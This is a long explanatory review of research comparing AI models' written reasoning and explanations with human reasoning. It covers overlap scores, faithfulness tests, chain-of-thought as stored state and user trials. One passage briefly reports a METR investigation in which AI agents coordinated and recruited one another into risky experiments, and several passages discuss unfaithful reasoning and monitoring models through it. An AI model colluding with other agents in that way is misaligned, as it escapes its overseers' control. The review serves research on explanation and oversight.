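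To compare remarks, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the remarks are unrelated. The model's remarks had an average similarity of 0.16 to what the student said next, or 0.19 with the extra context. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two students' remarks at the same step.

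In the test of coherence, GPT-4.1's remarks were more similar to the preceding context than the students' remarks were, by 0.22 in the first condition and 0.44 in the second. They were also much longer. GPT-4.1 produced a worked solution to the whole problem when a student had said only "Two atoms", and again after a student asked for a second hint.

The finding of overconfidence comes from a separate task, in which the model estimated the probability that a student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of the steps. The model's average estimate was 69% without the extra context and 83% with it. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead, the model predicted success 42% of the time without the context and 56% with it. In both formats, its predictions barely distinguished the steps that students got right from those they got wrong.

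A smaller model, WizardLM-2, gave similar results. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the instructions didn't describe how novices talk or what mistakes they make, so newer models with fuller instructions might do better. GPT-4.1 was imitating novices and didn't need these remarks to solve anything, so they provide little evidence about the reasoning a model uses to reach its own answer. The results do give designers a good reason to record real novices.

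### Matching difficulty and matching steps

Other studies compare only how much reasoning a problem takes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday questions to 142 people and 46 models. In one question, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, but people often answer that it gets warmer. Across 433 questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, tended to write more before answering the questions that fewer people got right. This held after the researchers controlled for the type of question and for how strongly another model favoured the right answer.

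The effect was small. The coefficient for the logarithm of length was −0.027. If the logarithm is natural, human accuracy is about two percentage points lower (0.027 × ln 2) for a text twice as long.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) used people's response times instead, timing 120 people as they chose which of two events better explained how a short story got from its beginning to its end. After adjustment for problem length, the correlation between people's times and the length of a model's reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

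Similar difficulty is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than similar steps, because the same problems can be hard for different procedures. In the Game of 24, a player with the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7 might calculate 7 − 2 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. Another might calculate 7 + 1 = 8, 8 × 6 = 48 and 48 ÷ 2 = 24. Both need three operations, and harder arithmetic would slow both down, but their intermediate results are different. Search graphs like those Wurgaft and colleagues built can distinguish these players, but a measure of effort can't. Arthur likewise treats the correlation as a fact to be explained, not as a claim that people and models share a mechanism.

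The length of a model's reasoning also depends on its effort setting. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing this setting in two related models did not alter how well reasoning length matched human effort. Comparing reasoning length across problems may therefore be informative at a fixed setting, even though the number of tokens means little by itself.

### Reasoning text as stored state

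Even if a model's written reasoning resembled human reasoning step by step, the model might have computed different steps. *State over Tokens* argues that the text serves as stored state, the information a process needs to continue.

It compares a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard while her memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down what she needs next, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking in between. A language model is in a similar position because only the tokens carry information from one round of computation to the next. Models save some internal results to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute all of these from the tokens.

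The paper illustrates the argument with a program that calculates Catalan numbers, a sequence that arises in counting problems. To find the number after 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the program pairs the sequence with its own reverse, multiplies each pair and adds the results:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

It writes down only 42. The program needs the earlier numbers, but nobody could read the method from them.

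A reader might also misunderstand what the numbers mean. Another program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work equally well. Similarly, a model's phrase "I need to reconsider this approach" might store something other than a decision to reconsider.

This argument shows that the two meanings can differ, but not how often they do. The paper acknowledges that training on an enormous amount of human writing may lead language models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. It leaves open whether one text can be both useful to the model and clear to a reader. The state most useful to a model might be repetitive or obscure to a reader, and a clear narrative might omit something the model needs.

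Editing the text can help distinguish the possibilities. If someone changes 14 to 15 in the first program's sequence, the next number becomes 44, as a reader would calculate. Changing 24 to 25 in the second program's sequence gives 54, which makes no sense to a reader who reads the numbers literally.

### Whether readers can follow the dependencies

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences a later sentence depends on in reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple mathematics problems. To identify these dependencies, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence.

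Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the later sentence, and showed how the later sentence would begin without that one. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody scored as high as 50%, and the most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen3's.

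In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a sensible reader might pick the one that gives the length of each sprint.

That question also shows a weakness in the test. The problem gives the length of the sprint, so deleting a sentence that repeats it removes no information. Deleting the filler changes what the model writes next, but perhaps not its calculation or its final answer. Many readers were probably looking for the logical basis of a sentence, which the test did not score. It would also help to know how well people do with human transcripts, but researchers cannot remove one thought from a person's reasoning and rerun it.

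*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step by its effect on the final answer. The model completes its text 50 times from the points before and after each step, and the researchers count how many completions reach the original answer. If 20 completions reach it before a step and 45 do afterwards, the step has raised the share from 40% to 90%. This measure would give little weight to a filler sentence that changed only the wording of the next one.

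### When the text carries the computation

Both models solved all of Levy and colleagues' problems, and a model's text seems to matter least on easy problems. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared two ways of predicting a model's answer partway through its reasoning. One applied a classifier to the model's internal activity, and the other used only the text so far. On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the classifier could often predict the answer well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder test, the two predictions improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, their rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

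*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly reports, from a step-by-step analysis, that the text a model writes after it has in effect settled on an answer does nothing to produce that answer, at least on tasks with simple answers.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) provides the best evidence against the view that a language model's written reasoning always has little influence on its answer. The text had little influence on easy tasks, but on hard ones it tightly constrained the answer, and errors in the text led to errors in the answer. The change came as tasks approached the limit of what the model could do.

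The paper does not refute the stored-state argument, which also predicts that a model will depend on its text when a problem needs more computation than it can do in one round. The paper measures whether the text affects the answer, not whether the text describes what happened inside the model. As with the edited Catalan sequences, it would be more informative to know whether a wrong number in the text changes the answer to the one a reader would calculate from it.

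Reasoning text can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether this text contains enough information for developers to monitor models, and the experiments suggest that it might. METR regards the text as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes a later METR investigation in which the raw reasoning of a large group of AI agents revealed that they were coordinating and recruiting one another into risky experiments. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) adds that a text can omit an influence on the answer without misdescribing those it mentions.

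In an older study that appears to conflict with this, Anthropic found that its models' reasoning was on average less faithful on harder questions. But the study tested whether the written reasoning mentioned a hint that the researchers had supplied, and a hint can make a hard question easy to answer. Anthropic also noticed that the unfaithful reasoning seldom helped the models reach their answers, which fits the idea that written reasoning matters when a model needs it to reach an answer.

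Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Similar comparisons with people seem to be lacking for the strongest models of late 2026. One obstacle is access. Levy and colleagues used open models because they could not examine the reasoning of proprietary ones such as Claude and ChatGPT. The results may also change as models improve. A stronger model may not need to write out its steps to solve a problem that DeepSeek-R1 could solve only that way. Its text could then look just as careful but contribute less to its answer.

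## Measuring how closely an explanation follows human reasoning

A score for fidelity to human reasoning compares an explanation with a record of how people handled the same case. It can compare the features the explanation cites, the weight or order it gives them, the steps it shows, or the decisions it implies. An explanation can score well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an explanation that deducted points for debt share and missed payments would cite exactly the features the loan officer used but get some of his decisions wrong.

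### Overlap between cited features

Researchers who study text usually ask people to highlight the words that justify a judgment, then count how many of those words the explanation also includes. Suppose a person marks five words in a post they judge offensive. If the explanation includes six words, three of which the person also marked, the count is three.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
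| Precision (share of the explanation's words that the person marked) | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| Recall (share of the person's words that the explanation marked) | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| F1 (a balance of precision and recall) | 2 × 3/(6 + 5) | 0.55 |
| Intersection over union (shared words out of all words that either marked) | 3/8 | 0.38 |

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made these scores a standard for language models. It put seven datasets into one format, ranging from film reviews to reports of medical trials, all with passages that people had marked as evidence. One of its scores, IOU F1, counts a cited passage as correct only if its intersection over union with a marked passage is above 0.5. With this cut-off, a small difference can decide whether a passage counts. If the person marked words 4 to 8 of the post and the explanation cited words 6 to 11, the passage would not count. If the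 explanation cited words 5 to 10 instead, the two passages would share four of the seven words they cover together, a ratio of 0.57, and the passage would count in full.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied the same scores to 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and two or three people highlighted the reasons in each hateful or offensive post, marking between five and six words on average. Which model looked better depended on the score. The attention weights of BERT, an older language model, scored higher than those of a smaller network on word-level F1 (0.497 against 0.369) but lower on IOU F1 (0.130 against 0.167).

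Newer benchmarks still use this approach. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses both scores for hate speech in several languages. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses ClickMe, a dataset of photographs in which people highlighted the regions they found most informative for recognising the object.

Overlap scores ignore whether a feature counted for or against a decision. An explanation that cited smoking would score the same whether Backlund's doctors counted smoking for or against the drug. Word-by-word scores also treat a synonym as a miss. People often mark only enough evidence to support their answer, so an explanation can lose points for citing a second passage that is just as good. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with this by having people mark all the evidence in some of their test sets.

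The highlighted words are also only a report of someone's reasons. In HateXplain, the person who highlighted a post had not always labelled it, so some highlights justify another person's decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes researchers had secretly switched. A high overlap score therefore shows that an explanation matches people's stated reasons, which may not be their actual ones.

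### Weights and order

Many explanations give every feature a weight instead of picking a few. Researchers can check whether the features people marked have higher weights than the rest. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the share of pairs of one marked and one unmarked feature in which the marked feature has the higher weight. If a person marks two words out of five and the explanation ranks them first and third, the marked word has the higher weight in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random weights score 0.5 on average.

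The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision as the cut-off falls and the explanation includes more words. Explanations score higher when they rank the words people marked above the rest, which matters when people mark only a few words in a long text.

For decisions based on a table of facts, researchers can correlate the explanation's weights with weights fitted to a person's past decisions, as in policy capturing. For images, they can compare a map of the regions that influenced the model's decision with a record of where people looked. Gaze data is easy to collect and doesn't depend on people's accounts of their own reasoning, but people may look at something without using it in their decision.

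None of these scores measures how the features combine. An explanation that ranks debt share above missed payments matches the order of the loan officer's checks, whether it applies a separate limit to each feature or adds the two features together.

### Chance levels and the human ceiling

Marking words at random also produces some overlap. Six words chosen at random from the 20-word post would include 6 × 5/20 = 1.5 of the person's words on average, for an F1 of 0.27. About 13% of the time they would include three or more, enough for an F1 of 0.55. That score on one post is therefore weak evidence that the explanation follows the person's reasons, but the same average over hundreds of posts would be much stronger evidence.

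Chance levels vary so much that raw scores from different datasets are hard to compare. When DeYoung and colleagues gave words random weights, the AUPRC was 0.014 on the medical reports, where the evidence is a tiny part of a long article, and 0.594 on short common-sense questions. They also tested LIME, which hides parts of the input, records how the model's answer changes and fits a simple formula to the results. On the common-sense questions it scored 0.544, which is below chance.

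Random marking is sometimes too easy a standard. People look near the middle of almost any picture, so a map that always highlights the centre will partly match their gaze. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) subtracts the score of such a map from each model's score. A similar baseline for offensive posts would be a short list of insults, since the three words that people most often highlighted appear in 47% of the offensive posts in HateXplain.

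An explanation's score also has an upper limit, because people disagree. If one person marks the first two words of a sentence and another marks the last two, no explanation can match both. The highest-scoring explanation would cite all four words, which gives an F1 of 0.67 with each person. Agreement between people therefore shows how high a score we can reasonably expect.

DeYoung and colleagues found that people's markings agreed with the reference markings at an F1 of 0.87 for checking facts (based on only 24 documents) and 0.62 for answering questions about Wikipedia passages. One of their models scored 0.81 on the first task, close to the human figure, but only 0.13 on the second, far below it.

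A score can include both limits:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (human agreement − chance)

If a second person's markings of the 20-word post had an F1 of 0.80 with the first person's, the explanation's adjusted score would be (0.55 − 0.27)/(0.80 − 0.27), or about 0.5. This means the explanation's F1 of 0.55 is roughly halfway between chance and human agreement.

Researchers have to estimate agreement between people the same way they score the explanation. An explanation that cites the words most people choose can agree with each person better than any two people agree with each other, so comparing the explanation with a group average but people with other individuals would inflate the explanation's score. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by randomly splitting participants into two halves 20 times. It measures how well one half's average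 map predicts the other's and reports each model's score as a percentage of that figure. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) calculates human agreement separately for each picture, which shows whether a model has improved in general or only on pictures with one obvious thing to look at.

Low agreement between people may reflect real differences in how they reason. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's highlights scored 0.49 for agreement in HateXplain and 0.62 in a Portuguese dataset marked by two experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority marked, so a word that one person in three considered decisive gets a value of zero. Muscato and colleagues also test giving such a word a value of one third. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues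 that a single reference explanation merges different but valid views.

Disagreement may also come from poor data. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts that a model had apparently misclassified and found 335 problematic, such as posts labelled "normal" that contained slurs. They only checked posts where the model disagreed with the label, so the problem is probably less common in the rest of the dataset. Where the reference is wrong, an explanation that scores higher for matching it may be worse.

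### Matching steps

To compare an explanation's steps with a person's, researchers need a record of the person's reasoning, such as a coded think-aloud transcript. The simplest method counts the additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of steps into the other.

In a Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 7, a player calculates 7 − 1 = 6, 6 − 2 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. An explanation shows 7 − 2 = 5, 5 − 1 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. Two of the three steps need replacing to match the player's, so the similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

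A search graph like those Wurgaft and colleagues built can show similarities that a sequence of steps doesn't. The player's first step leaves {2, 6, 6} and the explanation's leaves {1, 5, 6}, but both have {4, 6} left after the second step and finish in the same way. Graphs are also better when the order of two steps doesn't matter. An officer may check an applicant's address before her employer or the other way round. A strict comparison of sequences would penalise an explanation for using a different order from the officer's, but a comparison of graphs that link each step only to the steps it depends on would not.

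The scores depend on someone's judgment of which steps are the same. For example, coders might count "she can't afford it" and "her debt share is too high" as one step or two. Disagreement between coders limits how high a step score can go, just as disagreement about which words to highlight limits overlap scores.

Another reason to report precision and recall separately is that the record of a person's reasoning has gaps. If a step appears only in the explanation, the person may have taken it too but not mentioned it because it was well practised. A step that the person mentioned but the explanation lacks is better evidence of a mismatch.

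Experts can also score steps against a rubric. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviewers of written reasoning typically check whether each step is correct, whether the steps are coherent and in a logical order, and whether they are enough to justify the answer. These checks of quality are useful, but an explanation could pass all of them with a method that no expert uses. To measure fidelity to human reasoning, the rubric has to cover whether an expert would have taken each step at that point. Clancey's evaluation plan for NEOMYCIN assessed the system's performance separately from its accuracy as a model of human reasoning. The breast-imaging rubric measured a third thing, adherence to a guideline.

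The choice of experts also matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language may convince a layperson, while a doctor reading the same explanation would notice that the reasoning is flawed.

### Predicting what people do

If an explanation contains a procedure, researchers can run it on new cases and see whether it predicts what people decide. People don't have to describe their own reasoning for this test. The procedure must be specific enough to run, so a list of cited features can't be tested this way.

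The simplest score is the share of a person's decisions that the procedure predicts correctly. But people make slips, and a procedure that gave the person's actual choice a 45% chance was closer than one that gave it 1%. Researchers therefore often have the procedure assign a probability to each possible choice, then calculate its likelihood, the probability it gave to the whole series of decisions the person made. Since this means multiplying many small numbers, they add their logarithms instead.

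A procedure with more adjustable numbers can nearly always achieve a higher likelihood, partly by fitting the person's slips. A penalty for each adjustable number corrects for this. One common version is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

L is the likelihood, k is how many numbers the researcher adjusted to fit the data, and n is the number of decisions. A lower score is better.

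Suppose a researcher has two candidate explanations for 100 decisions by a loan officer. The first uses two rules, each with an adjustable limit. The second adds up points for five features, each with an adjustable weight, and compares the total with a fixed cut-off. Both also have an adjustable rate for how often the officer slips.

| | Two rules | Points for five features |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions predicted correctly | 90 | 92 |
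| Adjustable numbers | 3 | 6 |
| Misfit (−2 ln L) | 65.0 | 55.8 |
| Penalty (k ln 100) | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| BIC | 78.8 | 83.4 |

The points formula fits better, but not by enough to justify three more adjustable numbers. The researcher could also test whether the extra weights captured a real pattern by fitting both candidates to half the decisions and comparing their predictions for the other half.

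Errors can be more informative than correct answers, because many procedures can solve an easy problem but they tend to fail on different problems and in different ways. A procedure for the Game of 24 that tried division as readily as addition would solve many problems that people fail, so it would be a poor account of how people play.

Response times can distinguish procedures that always give the same answers. Two loan officers might both test applicants for debt and missed payments, but in opposite orders. When an applicant fails only the debt test, the officer who checks debt first can stop there, while the other has to do both tests. If an officer refuses these applicants faster than those who fail only on missed payments, this supports an explanation that puts debt first. An explanation in which the officer adds up points for every applicant predicts no such difference. Response times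 are noisy, though, because they also depend on how long the file is and how tired the officer is.

As with CoXAM, good predictions don't prove that people followed the procedure, because a different one might fit equally well. Predicting choices, errors and times together makes this less likely, since a wrong procedure would have to match all three.

### Tests of faithfulness

None of these scores involves the AI model. Readers can't learn anything about the bank's model from the two rules that predict all the loan officer's decisions. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the model's input and observing the effect on its output.

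ERASER includes two tests that remove words from the input, *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability for its answer falls when researchers delete the words an explanation cites. Sufficiency is how much it falls when they keep only those words. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a post is offensive, and this drops to 35% without the cited words and to 80% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the explanation gives each word a weight, researchers can remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

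In other tests, researchers edit the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes one in which they insert a word into the text. If the new word changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the word.

In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test their system for recognising emotions and pain from facial movements, such as a lowered brow. The system uses a diagram of which movements count towards which emotion. Removing a movement that the diagram marks as a cause should shift the prediction in the expected direction, and removing an irrelevant one should leave it almost unchanged. The second check catches a model whose prediction changes whichever movement is removed. The test shows only whether the model follows the diagram, which may itself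 be wrong.

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check an explanation by restoring missing information. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. Kamalov hid some test results from a model that predicted dementia, and the software filled the gaps with substitutes such as average values. The explanations gave 12–23% of their total weight to the hidden tests. A doctor might well believe that a patient's brain scan had influenced the prediction when the model had received only an average. Language models then turned the explanations into reports, some of which stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov checked these statements by restoring the real results. Without a verification step, the statements were right only 27–41% of the time.

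A cruder check is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the method explains nothing about that model, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes.

These tests also have weaknesses. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either word may change nothing because the other is enough, even though the model used both. Deleting words also produces odd text, which the model may handle differently from normal text. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may give different answers to the same input, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may even keep predicting a review's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. An explanation that cited those words was probably unfaithful, but the test doesn't show what the model used instead.

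Faithfulness tests can also give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training a model to do better on one test for written reasoning did not consistently improve its results on others. Researchers who report faithfulness therefore need to name the test they used.

### Evidence that agreement and faithfulness come apart

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of weighting words in the same models. The table shows results for film reviews. Higher scores are better in both columns.

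| Source of the weights | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Attention agreed with people much better than LIME did, and LIME's agreement was barely above chance. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest had a larger effect on the model. On some of the other datasets, though, LIME agreed with people more than attention did.

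Mathew and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a small network to focus its attention on words people had highlighted. Its agreement with people, measured by AUPRC, rose from 0.643 to 0.841. But comprehensiveness, which measures how much the emphasised words influence the answer, barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.281. The same training reduced BERT's agreement with people from 0.778 to 0.626, so it doesn't reliably make explanations look more human.

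In the most thorough test, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel made pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and gave the model a shortcut. In some sets, for example, a coloured square in the corner usually matched the type of clothing, so a model could often get the answer without using the clothes. They measured how well an explanation agreed with human reasons by how much of its weight it put on the clothes.

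Researchers compared two ways of training models with human reasons. The first penalised the model when its explanation put weight on parts of the picture outside the clothes. The second changed the training pictures, for example by removing everything except the clothes. The researchers then tested the models on pictures where a shortcut that worked in training no longer predicted the answer.

| Training method | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut | Clearest effect |
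|---|---|---|
| Correcting the explanation | 1.6 percentage points | Up to 14 points more of the explanation's weight on the clothes |
| Changing the pictures | 4.8 percentage points | More reliance on the clothes, if the shortcut was easy to separate from them |

Correcting the explanations mainly improved how they looked, while changing the pictures had more effect on what the model used. Neither reliably made explanations more faithful. In one case, combining the methods made the model more accurate and less dependent on the coloured square. Its explanations also pointed more to the clothes, but they scored worse on faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations had shifted further towards the clothes than the model had. Explanations from a model that had learned to use the square, and was trained without human reasons, could be highly faithful because they pointed to the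 square.

The pictures were artificial, and shortcuts in real pictures may be harder to identify. But using artificial pictures let the researchers show a model the shortcut or the clothes alone, and so measure what it relied on without trusting any explanation.

A July 2026 study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They trained four language models to detect biased news sentences, each with and without the words that experts had highlighted. They used AUROC to measure agreement. To assess faithfulness, they masked the experts' words, restored the activity of up to 30 of the model's attention components and measured how much of its ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences returned.

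They found no consistent relationship between the two scores. The model with the highest agreement, 0.687, recovered almost nothing, and several with lower agreement recovered more. The researchers acknowledge that eight versions are too few to rule out a relationship. Their second score also measures whether a small part of the model can produce the decision. A model could rely on exactly the words its explanation cites and still score badly if it spread the computation over hundreds of components. The study therefore supports measuring the two properties separately, but it provides less evidence than Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment about whether human-looking explanations are false.

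### Why agreement with people is still worth measuring

If an explanation's agreement with human reasoning doesn't establish its faithfulness, researchers should stop using agreement as evidence of what a model did, and might reasonably consider no longer measuring it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that testing faithfulness requires some kind of intervention, and that checking whether a reader finds the explanation plausible isn't enough.

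A faithfulness test can't show whether an explanation follows human reasoning. The letter about the applicant's car would pass any sound test of faithfulness, although the loan officer would never have reasoned that way. A bank that wants its officers to check the model's reasoning in familiar terms therefore has to compare the explanation with how the officers reason. Expert markings, in turn, can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) assumes that passages marked by cancer experts are plausible explanations of a diagnosis, but still tests whether they are faithful to the model, which may rely on other parts of the report.

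Adding the two kinds of score together hides the difference. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) calculates an overall score by adding word-level F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness and subtracting sufficiency. Two invented explanations show the problem:

| | F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
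| Explanation B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

An explanation can match the reasons people would give but have little to do with the model's answer. Another explanation might cite the words that determined the answer, even if people would not have chosen most of them. Someone checking a model for errors needs the second kind and could be badly misled by the first.

Scoring faithfulness and agreement with people separately lets readers use the first score to interpret the second. If an explanation is faithful, low agreement means the model reasons differently from people, and an expert can investigate whether it has found something useful or is relying on an irrelevant feature, such as a coloured square. If the explanation is unfaithful, low agreement could come from the model, the explanation or both. High agreement is no more informative in that case, especially if the developers trained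 the explanation to agree with people.

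## Whether human-like explanations help people decide

An explanation can match human reasoning or be faithful to the model without helping people make better decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers have people decide similar cases with different kinds of support and compare their answers with the correct ones. Anyone who always accepts the model's answer is exactly as accurate as the model. To do better, people have to reject some of its mistakes while keeping most of its correct answers.

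### Classifying emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two trials of concept bottleneck models with 705 participants in total. In the first trial, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The task was familiar, but some of the concepts, such as "time pressure", were open to interpretation. In the second, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Few would have known the birds, but concepts such as "striped chest" were easy to see.

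Each person judged ten items without feedback, eight of which the model had classified correctly. One group had no support, and a second saw only the label the model had assigned. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the label changed.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
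| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support beat no support on emails, but only the two kinds with concepts did on sparrows. The difference between the concept groups and the label group on sparrows was only three or four points and not statistically significant. Concepts did not significantly beat the label overall in either trial.

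People who saw fixed concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The model got only two emails in ten wrong, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy and is hard to see in the averages. It could still matter a great deal where the model's mistakes have serious consequences. However, the difference was only just significant, and there was no significant difference of this kind in the sparrow trial.

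People mostly used the option to change concepts as the designers intended. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. They were also more accurate on the birds whose concepts they changed (88% versus 79%). On emails, changing concepts made no significant difference to accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the changeable-concepts group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. Some of this gain may come from self-selection, because people who try out the concepts may be more careful to begin with, and the label-only group still includes people like those who were excluded. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since the same exclusion made no difference on emails. But extra care may help more when people can look for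 a striped chest than when they have to decide whether an email conveys time pressure. Comparing the complete groups avoids the self-selection problem, and in that comparison the option to change concepts added only about one percentage point.

The sparrow trial also excluded 38% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed had no support, so the unaided people who remained may have been unusually attentive. If so, the trial underestimates how much the support helped.

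Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use them. This is plausible, but the two tasks differed in difficulty and clarity, and one used text while the other used pictures. The concepts also came from existing datasets rather than a record of how participants reasoned. The trials therefore tested whether understandable features help people, not whether a closer match to their own reasoning does.

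### The reader's own beliefs

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theoretical reason why explanations often fail to improve decisions. They distinguish three things a person might understand: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. An explanation derived only from the model can help people predict the model's answer. But the researchers proved that once people have seen that answer, the explanation can't improve their understanding of the correct answer or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring relevant beliefs about the task.

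If Y is the correct answer, X the case, g the model and E the explanation, the central step is

P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g)

The explanation comes from the model, so it contains only information about the correct answer that the model already has. The proof also assumes that the model already gives the best answer it can. So someone who knows nothing about the task can't do better than accept that answer.

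Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but it can't tell whether that is a good reason.

A human reader can draw on beliefs about relevance (whether a feature should count) and mechanism (how it should count). The loan officer would doubt a refusal based on the age of a car because he considers it irrelevant. He would also doubt an approval that gave points for missed payments, because they should count against the applicant.

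Explanations can also give people new beliefs. One model used the word "Chicago" to help judge whether a hotel review was fake, which puzzled readers. The fake reviews in its data came from crowdworkers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the neighbourhood. A reader who works this out learns to look for such details in other reviews.

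To see how beliefs affect people's use of explanations, researchers asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 from their age and education. Participants saw a model's answer and which feature had mattered more to it, both of which the researchers had made up. For 106 people, the features were labelled only "A" and "B", which left them little basis for judging the answer. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the real names.

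The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

| Model's answer | Feature the explanation highlighted | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| What they would expect | Education | 90.7% |
| What they would expect | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |

The first two rows show the effect of the explanation alone, because the model gave the same answers in both. An explanation that fitted people's beliefs raised agreement by seven points. The much larger drop in the last two rows is probably due to the answers, which people would have rejected even without an explanation.

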